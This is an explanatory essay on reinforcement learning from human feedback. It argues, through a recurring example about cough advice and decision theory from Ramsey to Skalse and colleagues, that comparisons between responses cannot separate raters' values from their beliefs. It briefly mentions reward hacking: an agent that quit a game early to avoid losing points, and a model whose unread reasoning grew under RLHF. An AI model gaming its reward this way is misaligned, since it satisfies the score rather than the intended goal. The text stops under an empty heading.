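# Human feedback compares responses, not their consequences

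## What do raters compare, and what stays out of their sight?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. Developers use it mainly for language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because much of what those systems write has no simple measure of success. Someone who reads two answers can usually tell which is better without being able to define a good answer, and RLHF turns many thousands of such choices into a training signal. The people who make these choices, called raters, compare responses, which can be answers, plans or short stretches of behaviour. People care mostly about the consequences, meaning whatever happens in the world after somebody uses a response, and none of that has happened yet when the rater chooses.

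### From choices to a trained model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that its designer has defined in advance. Defining it well is hard. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward would suit a household robot. They also list cases where a hand-written reward led to behaviour that scored well without doing what the designer intended, such as quitting a game early to avoid losing points. The alternative is to infer the goal from comparisons, an approach they trace to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011.

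OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how the procedure works for language. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with a model that they had already tuned on example answers. Contractors from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, to predict the contractors' choices as well as possible. Finally, without any further ratings from contractors, they trained the policy, which is the model's rule for choosing what to do in each situation (here, what to write after a given prompt). The policy produced a response, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm shifted the policy towards higher scores, with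 a penalty for straying far from its starting point.

Some developers train the policy directly on raters' choices. Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons for training a separate reward model first: developers can fit it with standard methods, test it on its own, and use it to score responses that no person has rated.

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the logistic choice model, which Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, traces to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If responses A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

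$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, which approaches certainty as the lead grows. The formula allows for noise, which is common in real data. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with one another in more than a quarter of cases. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention.

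### A cough and two answers

Suppose a user says they have had a cough for weeks and asks what to do. Response A is "rest, you will be fine", and response B is "see a doctor". Three consequences matter. The first is an easy recovery, in which the cough clears up by itself. The second is a recovery after some trouble, in which the user gets well only after an appointment and perhaps tests or treatment. The third is untreated illness, in which the cough was a symptom of something that needed care and did not get it.

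A rater who weighs consequences needs two ingredients, and may supply both without noticing. One is a utility for each consequence, a number for how good it is by the rater's own values. The other is the rater's beliefs, the probabilities the rater gives to the consequences of each response. The *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which Lambert quotes, already told its readers to consider "not only the good and evil in itself, but also the probability". Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding up gives the expected utility of the response, its response score:

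$$s(\text{response}) = \sum_{\text{consequences}} P(\text{consequence} \mid \text{response}) \times \text{utility}(\text{consequence})$$

Suppose an easy recovery is worth 10, a recovery after some trouble 8, and an untreated illness 0. The rater thinks response A leads to an easy recovery nine times in ten and to an untreated illness otherwise, while B always leads to a recovery after some trouble. A then has an expected value of 9 and B has 8. Under the logistic choice model, the rater picks A, "rest, you will be fine", about 73% of the time.

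This rater is an idealisation. Expected utility rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which assumes that a person's preferences are complete and consistent in certain ways. In Lambert's view, essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during the work, depend on framing, and are sometimes circular. A real rater may also prefer response B because its tone is kinder or its layout neater, and the reward model then includes tone and layout in the same single number. The idealised rater is still worth studying because it is the favourable case. If nobody can infer values for consequences from choices that follow the formula exactly, messier choices are unlikely to reveal them.

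### What the rater does not see

How the system arrived at a response can matter too, and the response may not show it. Response A might follow from a careful reading of everything the user had written about the cough, or from a guess, and the text could be the same either way. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a language model from the chip company NVIDIA that had a mild form of this problem. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but during RLHF the judge compared only the final answers. Responses rapidly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning that the judge never read. NVIDIA's engineers did not regard this as cheating, since more reasoning can improve an answer, but the prompts seldom needed it, so they added a reward for brevity. With an agent that sends emails or edits files, the unread part can include actions it has already taken. Raters can judge the separate steps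 of the work if developers show them, which researchers call process supervision.

Raters finish in minutes, so they can't see how the cough turns out weeks later. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They asked instead about more specific properties, such as whether the text contained violent content or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. A reader can answer most of these questions from the text alone. The form still had a box for harmful advice, which requires raters to predict consequences.

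OpenAI has since described a similar limit for the model. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rules for model behaviour, says the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". A contractor who reads the same conversation has no more information about these than the assistant does.

Raters miss effects on other people for a different reason, which is that those people do not appear in the conversation. If the cough is infectious, it matters to the user's family and colleagues whether the user rests at home. If the user takes a doctor's appointment, another patient may wait longer. Even a rater who heard from the user a month later would learn how the user's cough went, but perhaps not how anyone else was affected.

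Sometimes the rater is the user. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how products such as ChatGPT have shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and how many others offer a thumbs-up button. A user knows their own medical history far better than a contractor does. But most people who ask about a cough and press the button will do so before they know how the illness turns out.

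### What rating instructions ask for

Companies give contractors detailed written instructions, which Lambert notes outsiders usually don't see. The InstructGPT guide is an early exception. The published excerpt tells raters to judge whether a response is helpful, truthful and harmless, and it defines harm by a response's effects: physical, psychological or social harm to people, damage to property or the environment, and harm to institutions. "Bad real-world advice" also counts. If two responses are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters should ask which is "more likely to cause harm to an end user", and mark a tie if the task doesn't make this clear. In borderline cases, they should imagine being the customer and ask which response they would rather receive.

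The guide does direct raters to consider consequences, mainly those for the user. It normally allows them to prefer a much more helpful response to a slightly safer one, but not in high-stakes domains such as medical advice. In the cough example, a rater who thinks response A is even a little more dangerous should therefore usually rank response B first, but the rater still has to estimate whether A is more dangerous. This guide also applied only to the final evaluations. While the contractors were producing the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had them prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned from choices made under different priorities.

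The best public record of more recent practice is NVIDIA's dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair of responses. Each rater chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to the reverse, or declared neither response valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers. Some of the special instructions concerned features of the text itself, such as whether code had enough comments or whether an answer was in the right language.

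Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to search the internet but forbade them to use language models. In the cough example, a search could show how often a lasting cough turns out to be serious, which would improve the rater's beliefs considerably but not reveal what happened to this user. The raters agreed closely, scoring 0.89 where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the researchers kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. High agreement suggests that the raters were not careless, but it is weaker evidence that they judged the consequences correctly, since three raters who all underestimate the danger of a cough can still agree perfectly.

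### When the rater is a model

Much of the feedback in 2026 comes from models rather than people. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert recounts that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. Cost is an obvious reason. He estimates that one human preference costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert acknowledges in the textbook that the exact mix of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown.

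The stand-ins differ in how much they draw on human judgment. In Constitutional AI, an early method, Anthropic gave a model a prompt, two answers and some written principles, and the model picked the answer that fitted the principles better. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's engineers trained a judge model largely on human comparisons, including those of Wang and colleagues and votes from Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. The judge then compared responses during training. Comparing every pair of the 16 responses to each prompt would take 120 judgments, so the engineers arranged the responses in a circle and had the judge compare each with the next, which takes 16. For a later model, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), they went back to comparing every pair.

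The Chinese company DeepSeek moved further away from human ratings. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it checks easily verified work, such as code, with rules and tests. For everything else, it replaced the usual reward model with the model being trained, which scores responses against rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. The company reports needing "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

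Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the gap between a response and its consequences. The model reads the same texts a contractor would, before anyone has acted on them. If it was trained on human choices, it learned the raters' expectations about outcomes along with their values. If it follows a rubric, the rubric's writer had to guess which features of an answer tend to lead to good outcomes. A model may have more medical knowledge than the average contractor and better predict how a cough will develop. Its scores would then rest on better predictions, but they would still be scores for responses.

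### Why values for consequences would be worth having

Utilities are useful even when the reward model already scores responses, because they can carry over to cases where the old scores fail. In the earlier example, the rater gave response A a 9 and response B an 8. Suppose the user now mentions thirty years of heavy smoking, and the rater lowers the chance of an easy recovery after response A from 90% to 70%. Response A now scores 7 and response B still scores 8, so the order flips. The utilities of 10, 8 and 0 haven't changed, so anyone who had them could work out the new ranking from the new probabilities without asking the rater again.

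A response that nobody has compared with anything can be scored the same way. Let response C be "rest for a week, and see a doctor if you are still coughing". Suppose that, for the original user, it leads to an easy recovery 80% of the time and a recovery after some trouble the other 20%. Its score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, higher than either of the others. The probabilities could come from a clinical study instead of the rater, and a better study could replace them later.

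A reward model still scores response C and the smoker's conversation, by extrapolating from its training texts. The score will often be sensible, but it is reliable only to the extent that responses with similar wording have similar consequences. A single sentence about smoking can greatly change the likely consequences while barely changing the text. Developers already treat old comparisons with some caution. Lambert reports that they prefer comparisons between responses from the current family of models, because different models write differently, and that some have collected new ratings over many rounds. He also notes that the winning response is often just the best of those compared and may be wrong.

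Utilities vary between people and over time. An appointment costs more to someone who loses a day's pay for it, so a recovery after some trouble may be worth 8 to one user and 5 to another. Including the lost pay in the description of the consequence accounts for part of this difference, but people's values can also change. Still, how bad it is to leave a serious illness untreated probably varies less from one conversation to the next than the chance that a given piece of advice leads there. But a company only has a record that raters tended to choose A over B, and a rater with different values and expectations could have left the same record.

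## Can choices alone separate what people value from what they expect?

### Two raters with the same record

A response's score is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, so we can easily construct two raters who value and expect different things but make the same choices. Consider the user with the cough again, but with new numbers that make untreated illness worse. An easy recovery is worth 1, a recovery after some trouble 0.6, and an untreated illness −2. Response A, "rest, you will be fine", actually leads to an easy recovery 80% of the time and to an untreated illness 20% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. Response B, "see a doctor", always leads to a recovery after some trouble, so it is worth 0.6, and by these values the user should see a doctor.

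One rater, the optimist, has these values but thinks that resting goes wrong only 5% of the time. The optimist scores A at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85 and, under the logistic choice model, prefers it to B with probability 0.56. Another rater, the stoic, knows the true odds but hardly minds being ill, and values an untreated illness at 0.25. The stoic scores A at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and so prefers it to B with the same probability. A company cannot tell the two raters apart from their choices between A and B, however many times it asks them.

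The comparison determines only the product of the chance of illness and how much worse an illness is than an easy recovery. A's score is 1 minus this product, which is 0.15 for both the optimist (0.05 × 3) and the stoic (0.2 × 0.75). A rater who saw a 1% chance of something 15 points worse than an easy recovery would fit just as well.

The difference matters when somebody uses the values. If both raters learn that the risk is really 20%, the optimist switches to favouring B and the stoic's preference stays the same. If the user is a heavy smoker with a 40% risk, A is worth −0.2 by the optimist's values, far below B, but 0.7 by the stoic's, still above B, so a company that mistook the optimist for a stoic would keep telling smokers to rest.

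### How Ramsey and Savage read beliefs off choices

Philosophers and economists met this problem long before anyone trained a language model. In an essay of 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how to work out both a person's beliefs and their utilities from the gambles they would accept. He began with an event the person does not care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin. Suppose someone prefers prize $x$ to prize $y$, but does not mind whether heads brings $x$ and tails $y$ or the other way round. That person must think heads and tails equally likely. The coin can then measure utilities, because a prize that is exactly as good as an even chance of $x$ or $y$ lies halfway between them. Beliefs about other events come last. If the person is indifferent between a prize $z$ for certain and a gamble that pays $x$ if it rains and $y$ if it stays dry, then, writing $u$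 for utility,

$$P(\text{rain}) = \frac{u(z) - u(y)}{u(x) - u(y)}$$

The statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a general theory in 1954. His theory has states of the world, which settle everything the person is unsure about, and acts, which assign a consequence to each state. A response to the user with the cough is an act in this sense. With response C from before, "rest for a week, and see a doctor if you are still coughing", the example looks like this:

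| Response | If the cough is harmless | If the cough is serious |
|---|---|---|
| A: rest | easy recovery | untreated illness |
| B: see a doctor | recovery after some trouble | recovery after some trouble |
| C: rest for a week, then see a doctor if needed | easy recovery | recovery after some trouble |

The probability that a response leads to a consequence is the total probability of the states in which it does. The optimist's 5% is therefore a belief that one cough in twenty is serious.

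Savage inferred beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if event E happens than if event F happens presumably thinks E is more likely. He proved that if a person's choices between acts obey certain axioms, then one utility function and one set of probabilities account for all of them. The choices determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

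The method makes strong assumptions, which *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines in detail. One axiom requires that the event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. Another requires that someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ in general also prefers $x$ to $y$ within every state they take seriously. The theory also requires the person to rank acts that have the same consequence in every state, such as response B. Another such act would be "untreated illness whatever the state of the cough", but a harmless cough leaves no illness to treat, so the rater would have to compare something that cannot happen.

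Savage's unique probabilities depend on a further assumption, not among the axioms, that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this assumption a convention without choice-theoretic meaning, because no pattern of choices could refute it.

### Changing the beliefs and the values together

A short formula shows why. Let $P(\omega)$ be the person's probability for state $\omega$ (omega), and let $u(c, \omega)$ be the utility of consequence $c$ in that state. Now choose any other probabilities $Q(\omega)$ that rule out none of the states, and adjust the utilities to match:

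$$v(c, \omega) = \frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)}\, u(c, \omega)$$

When $Q$ multiplies $v$, the two $Q$s cancel and leave $P$ times $u$. So, writing $r(\omega)$ for the consequence of response $r$ in state $\omega$,

$$\sum_{\omega} Q(\omega)\, v(r(\omega), \omega) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, u(r(\omega), \omega)$$

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) uses this form of the argument, in which every score stays exactly the same. This is slightly stronger than the theory of choice requires, since only the order of the scores matters there. Because the scores are identical, the logistic choice model predicts the same choice frequencies for both sets of beliefs and values, so the noise in people's choices can't be used to tell the two sets apart.

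The optimist gives 95% to a harmless cough and 5% to a serious one, while a second person holds the correct 80% and 20%. The second person's utilities then have to be about 1.19 times the optimist's when the cough is harmless and a quarter of the optimist's when it is serious. This makes a recovery after some trouble worth 0.71 in the harmless case and 0.15 in the serious one. Those values are plausible, because the trouble was an unnecessary appointment in the harmless case and treatment for a real disease in the serious one.

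Collecting ratings of more responses can distinguish some combinations of beliefs and utilities, but not all. Response C barely distinguishes the optimist from the stoic. The optimist scores it at 0.98 and the stoic at 0.92, so they prefer it to B 59% and 58% of the time. But someone with correct beliefs and utilities of 1, 0.525 and −0.125 agrees with the optimist about every pair drawn from A, B and C, though that person's utilities do not vary with the state. Adding a miracle pill that brought an easy recovery in both states would distinguish this person from the optimist, but no response could distinguish the person whose utilities follow the formula.

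Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same point in 1990 with currencies. Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. A trader is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar if a different one of these rates occurs. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader in all three cases, the trader must think the rates equally likely. But the tickets can also be described as paying 100, 125 and 150 yen. If a yen is worth the same in all three cases, the trader must think the ticket with the smallest yen payout is the most likely to pay, and the probabilities are about 41%, 32% and 27%. The same choices appear to reveal different beliefs depending on which currency the observer treats as having a constant value. Knowing which currency the trader spends could help the observer decide, but the choices between tickets don't provide that information.

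Choices reveal only some kinds of variation in utilities. Baccelli discusses an example from a letter the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, and someone offers him bets to learn what he thinks her chances are. Suppose he thinks they are even. If he would enjoy money only half as much after her death, he bets as if her chance of surviving were two in three. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he bets as if he were certain she would live. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms. But if grief would make him more cautious with money, the odds implied by his bets would shift with the stakes, and an observer could see that something was wrong. An observer could also see this if he would prefer less money to more after her death. So a rater's perfect consistency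 is no evidence that their utilities stay the same from state to state. Baccelli adds that the problem affects measuring utilities as much as measuring beliefs.

Savage answered Aumann by describing the consequences more fully, as "50 dollars, and the operation has failed". For the cough, that would mean separating recovery after an unnecessary appointment from recovery after treatment for a serious illness. This description is better, but now no consequence occurs in both states, so nothing links the scale of utilities in one state to the scale in the other. To restore the link, the rater would have to evaluate treatment for a serious illness in someone whose cough was harmless. Tsakas reports that Savage told Aumann the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

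### What richer choices can add

Since probabilities and utilities enter the score only as products, one way to separate them is to change the probabilities while the utilities stay fixed. The economist Jacques Drèze began developing this idea in the 1950s. He wanted to separate them because people often say that a medical decision should use the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities, and this reason would suit RLHF well.

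Drèze's example is a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores. There may be no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. The sailor can take on a crew, which makes a broken mast less likely relative to minor damage, or wait for tomorrow's forecast, which changes the odds of a storm. A decision theorist offers the sailor bets with a different payout in each state. Suppose adding 500 dollars to the payout for minor damage and 2,000 dollars to the payout for a broken mast is worth as much to the sailor with a crew as without one. Because the crew changes the odds between those two states, the extra money's overall value would change if it added more utility in one state than in the other. So the 500 dollars must add as much utility as the 2,000. The forecast allows the same comparison between a storm and no storm. Once the theorist has a common unit of utility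 for all three states, they can work out the sailor's probabilities from the bets.

To work in general, the method needs one fewer independent shift in the probabilities than there are states, which is enough to link all the states. Drèze concedes that "many (most!) situations" will not provide that many.

Karni's version relies on bets that compensate exactly for bad luck. In one of his examples, a person takes a cholesterol test and then chooses a diet and an insurance policy. If the policy paid just enough to make having heart disease as good as being healthy, its holder would have no reason to change diet after a bad result, and an observer could recognise the policy by that. But such a policy may not exist. Drèze points out that in life insurance the utilities of being alive and being dead are unlikely to overlap, which is why his own method needs only equal gains.

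Baccelli objects that Drèze's method does not help when the person cannot influence events, and Mr Smith cannot influence whether his wife survives. The responses that raters compare do change the probabilities of consequences, so half of the method is already in place. But nobody offers raters payouts that depend on those consequences, such as 500 dollars if a stranger's cough turns out to be serious, so there is no common unit for the utilities in different states.

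Tsakas tries to infer beliefs from ordinary bets by choosing more carefully what people bet on. A disease has paralysed a man, and a researcher wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. Suppose she is indifferent about an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money matters equally to her whether or not he recovers, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. If it matters three times as much when he is well, she thinks he has a 75% chance. Now suppose he enters a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she should not care which he took, so bets on that question reveal her beliefs. Suppose they show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 60% if he recovers and 30% if he does not. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average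 to the 50% chance that he was given the drug. If $p$ is her probability that he recovers in the trial, then $0.6p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.5$, and $p$ is two thirds.

This also depends on an assumption about her values that would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. But it is much easier to believe that she is indifferent between a drug and a placebo, given the result, than that she is indifferent to her husband's health.

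### When choices reveal causal beliefs

A rater's expectations are also beliefs about causes, for example that rest lets a cough clear up, or that a doctor would catch an illness in time. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves that choices between interventions can reveal such beliefs. Suppose someone is indifferent between "give the antibiotic" and "give the antibiotic and also clear the infection by other means". Presumably this person thinks the antibiotic already clears the infection. An observer can work out the whole network of causes the person has in mind by asking about many such interventions, including some that apply only in certain circumstances.

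The person might also be indifferent because they do not care about the infection. Halpern and Piermont show that the network is unique exactly when a condition they call strong definiteness holds. The condition requires that, after any intervention, each remaining variable has only one value that the person thinks it would make no difference to set. In effect, the person has to care at least a little about everything in the network. The theorem also covers only single decisions by people who are sure how causes work and unsure only about background conditions. It determines the causes but not the probabilities, because utility in their model can depend on the background conditions and the rescaling formula therefore still applies to those conditions. A company could learn that a rater thinks rest cures only harmless coughs without learning how many coughs the rater thinks are harmless.

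*Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2022) starts from a chooser who learns from data. A doctor is considering an Alzheimer's drug that reduces plaque in the brain, and has records of 80 patients. Of the patients without plaque, 50% are healthy, compared with 40% of those with it, which favors the drug. But some patients also have protein tangles in the brain, and patients with plaque do better than those without it both among patients with tangles (30% healthy against 20%) and among patients without tangles (70% against 60%). A doctor who thinks plaque causes tangles uses the overall figures and prescribes the drug, while one who thinks tangles come first, and may have affected who got which treatment, compares patients within each tangle group and concludes that the drug does harm.

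A drug company could tell the two doctors apart by varying the records and counting prescriptions. Ellis and Thysen prove that such choices reveal which result the doctor cares about, which outside factors she corrects for, and the shortest causal chains she believes in. Longer chains can stay hidden, because a doctor who thinks plaque damages health partly by causing tangles may prescribe exactly like one who thinks it acts directly.

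In this model the company can even recover the doctor's utilities, up to the usual choice of zero and unit. But the company supplies the data, and the theory assumes the doctor correctly draws the inferences her causal picture implies, so her expectations are not really hidden. By contrast, a rater judging medical advice relies on school biology, family illnesses and half-remembered articles, which no company has a record of. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey that shares an author with the Alzheimer's example, concludes that this kind of theory is not yet ready for empirical use. Halpern and Piermont's method needs an impractical number of choices, and Ellis and Thysen's needs people who fit models to data without error.

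### Asking people directly

Baccelli thinks no complete solution can rely on choices alone. He builds on a theorem by Karni and David Schmeidler, in which Mr Smith also ranks lotteries over outcomes such as "50 dollars, and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery states the odds of its outcomes, so his rankings do not depend on his opinion of his wife's chances, and they show what money is worth to him in each state. His ordinary bets show the products of probability and utility, so dividing out the utilities leaves his beliefs. But for the husband to whom nothing would matter, even this method can establish only that he is indifferent rather than confident, not how likely he thinks his wife's death is.

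The drawback is that nobody could offer Mr Smith such a lottery. He has one opinion about the operation, and he cannot choose between a world where his wife has a 90% chance and one where she has a 40% chance. Economists who accept only choices as evidence find this hard to accept. It should bother developers of language models less, because the judgments that go into RLHF are already largely hypothetical. For example, a rater who prefers one answer about a stranger's cough is not choosing a treatment.

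In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued for asking people directly what they expect. Economists had usually inferred preferences from choices by assuming something about expectations, often that people forecast correctly. If a school leaver turned down university because they underestimated what graduates earn, economists using this method might wrongly conclude that the school leaver disliked studying. Manski proposed asking people for the percent chance of each outcome and analysing their answers together with their choices. The surveys he reviewed suggested that people were willing to answer such questions and that their answers were informative about events in their own lives, although they tended to round the percentages.

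The way people are asked about their beliefs seems to matter. Ambuehl and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which people spent 100 rounds with a system of three variables, then gave numerical probabilities for the effects of intervening in it and drew diagrams of what caused what. The probabilities predicted people's choices well, but the diagrams predicted neither the choices nor the probabilities. Free-text answers are hard to interpret consistently. In another study the survey covers, two research assistants turned people's written explanations of inflation into causal diagrams and agreed on the whole diagram only 51% of the time, or 21% when one of them saw an indirect effect. A system of three variables is much easier to judge after 100 rounds of practice than medicine is, so numerical probabilities may not predict choices as well there.

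The theory therefore needs data beyond ordinary comparisons. Any of three kinds would distinguish the optimist from the stoic: comparisons of described consequences, lotteries with stated odds, or stated probabilities.

| Question | Optimist | Stoic |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you prefer response A to response B? | 56% | 56% |
| How often do you prefer "recovery after some trouble" to "untreated illness"? | 93% | 59% |
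| How high must the stated risk of untreated illness be before you give up a chance of an easy recovery for a certain recovery after some trouble? | 13% | 53% |
| How likely is untreated illness after response A? | 5% | 20% |

The 93% and 59% figures assume that the logistic choice model holds for described consequences as it does for responses. The lotteries assume less, because they find the point where the rater is indifferent, which does not depend on how noisy the answers are. Working out the utilities from stated probabilities also requires ratings of suitably varied responses.

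Raters' beliefs still affect their answers to all of these questions to some extent. "Untreated illness" could mean a chest infection or lung cancer, and a rater will have some expectation about which. A longer description leaves less to guess, though writing good ones is a practical problem.

Ordinary rating data contain almost none of this. The InstructGPT contractors could mark a response as giving harmful advice, but that mark might mean a small chance of something terrible or a large chance of something unpleasant, so the original ambiguity remains. NVIDIA's raters wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Some may have mentioned what could happen to the user, but nobody asked them how likely it was. Their six grades measure the gap between two scores more finely than a simple choice does. But the gap between responses A and B is 0.25 for both the optimist and the stoic, so they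 would have no reason to pick different grades.

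## If a rater's beliefs are known, can the values behind the ratings be recovered?

Suppose a company learns that the optimist puts the risk of untreated illness after response A, "rest, you will be fine", at 5%. The company can rule out the stoic, who thinks the risk is 20%. It still doesn't know how bad the optimist thinks an untreated illness is, because the optimist's choices also depend on the utilities of the other two consequences. The company can set up equations for the three utilities, but whether they have only one solution depends on which responses the rater compared.

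### When the rater sees everything

The simplest case is a rater with nothing to guess. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed raters who compare complete courses of events, such as everything a robot did and everything that happened as a result. Each step has a reward, and the rater judges a course of events by its total. With unlimited data, the company knows exactly how often the rater prefers course X to course Y. If that probability is $p$ and the rater follows the logistic choice model, the company can run the S-shaped curve backwards to find the difference between the totals:

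$$G_X - G_Y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Comparing every course of events with the same reference course gives each course's total, up to a constant shared by all of them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this is enough to find the best policy, since the constant changes every policy's expected total by the same amount.

The total rewards do not determine how much each step contributes. Suppose a user rests for a week and then sees a doctor. Adding 3 to the reward for getting through the week and subtracting 3 from the reward for whatever comes next leaves the total unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that shifts of this kind are the only ambiguity when raters compare complete courses of events, apart from the rewards for steps that can never occur. This ambiguity disappears if raters also compare fragments, including a single step against nothing.

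### Why mistakes are informative

The method depends on raters making mistakes, because a rater who always picks the better of two known consequences reveals only how they rank the consequences. For example, a rater might assign a utility of 1 to an easy recovery, 0.6 to a recovery after some trouble and −2 to an untreated illness. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.5 would give the same ranking. But if response A in fact has an 80% chance of leading to an easy recovery and a 20% chance of leading to an untreated illness, its expected utility is 0.4 under the first set and 0.9 under the second. Response B, "see a doctor", is worth 0.6 under both, so B is better for the user under the first set and A is better under the second.

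Under the logistic model, the missing sizes can be recovered from how often the rater makes each choice, because mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. With the first set of utilities, the rater prefers a recovery after some trouble to an untreated illness 93% of the time, and with the second only 52%. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a rater always knows which consequence is better but presses the wrong button one time in twenty, they pick the better one 95% of the time however large the gap is, so the frequencies contain no information about its size.

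Choices between lotteries reveal the sizes without relying on noise. Skalse and colleagues show that if a rater never makes mistakes, choices between lotteries over courses of events determine the totals up to the choice of zero and unit. Once the company knows the rater's beliefs, it can treat each response as such a lottery.

### The belief matrix

Lang and colleagues write a rater's beliefs as a matrix. They study raters who see only part of what an AI agent did, so each row stands for something a rater might see and each column for a complete course of events. For consequences that come after a response, the matrix has one row per response and one column per consequence. With the columns in the order easy recovery, recovery after some trouble and untreated illness, the optimist's beliefs about responses A and B are

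$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $u$ is the list of utilities, the response scores are $Mu$. Now change the utilities by some list $d$. The scores change by $Md$, and the rater's choices stay the same exactly when every score changes by the same amount, $c$. Adding $c$ to every utility would also do this, because the probabilities in each row add up to 1. So if we subtract $c$ from every entry of $d$, what remains changes no score at all, which means that every row cancels it:

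$$M(d - c) = 0$$

The utilities can therefore be recovered up to a constant if and only if zero is the only change to them that every row cancels. This requires at least as many independent rows as consequences, meaning rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others.

Two rows are too few to determine the utilities of three consequences. Raising the utility of an easy recovery by 0.1 and lowering that of an untreated illness by 1.9 leaves A's score unchanged, because 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0, and B's score depends on neither utility. Reversing both changes also leaves the scores unchanged, so all three sets of utilities below produce identical choices between A and B.

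| Easy recovery | Recovery after some trouble | Untreated illness | A's score by the optimist's beliefs | A's value under the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | −3.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

Response B is worth 0.6 in every row, so the first two sets favour seeing a doctor and the last favours resting. Larger multiples of the same change could give A any value under the true odds. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that data revealing only the expected value of each action place no limit on an action's value in a new environment where its consequences have different probabilities. The optimist's choices have the same weakness, because the real world differs from the one the optimist imagines.

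One more response can remove the ambiguity. Suppose response D recommends a folk remedy that the optimist thinks leads to an easy recovery half the time and an untreated illness the other half, so its row is (0.5, 0, 0.5). D scores −0.5, −1.4 or 0.4 under the three sets of utilities, so the optimist would prefer A to D 79%, 90% or 61% of the time, respectively. Any change to the utilities would now change the score for at least one of the three rows, so the company can solve for the utilities.

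Response C, "rest for a week, and see a doctor if you are still coughing", also removes the ambiguity in principle, because its row is (0.95, 0.05, 0), but it hardly helps in practice. The optimist prefers C to B 59% of the time under the first set of utilities and 57% under the third. To distinguish these two sets of utilities at two standard errors, the company would need about 1,800 choices between C and B, compared with about 25 between A and D. So the most informative comparisons include a response that the rater thinks is dangerous. Developers who compare only responses from their latest models will have fewer such comparisons as the models improve.

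### When values add up over steps

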